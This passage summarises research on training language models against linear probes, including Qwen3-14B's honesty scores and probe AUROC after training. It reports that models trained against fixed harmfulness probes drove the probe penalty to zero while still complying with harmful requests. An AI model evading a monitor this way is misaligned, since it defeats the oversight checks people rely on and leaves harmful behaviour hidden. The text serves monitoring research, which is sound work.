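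Training a model directly against a fixed probe can fail completely. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the penalty from fixed harmfulness probes fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. Updating the probes after every training step worked better, and raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about the facts.

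New probes fitted to the trained Qwen model detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. But the test used labelled examples like those the probes were fitted on, and detecting dishonesty in these is easier than finding the errors that remain in the trained model's own writing. Anyone who uses a probe as a reward should therefore label a fresh sample of the trained model's outputs, test the old probe on it, and train a new one if accuracy has dropped.
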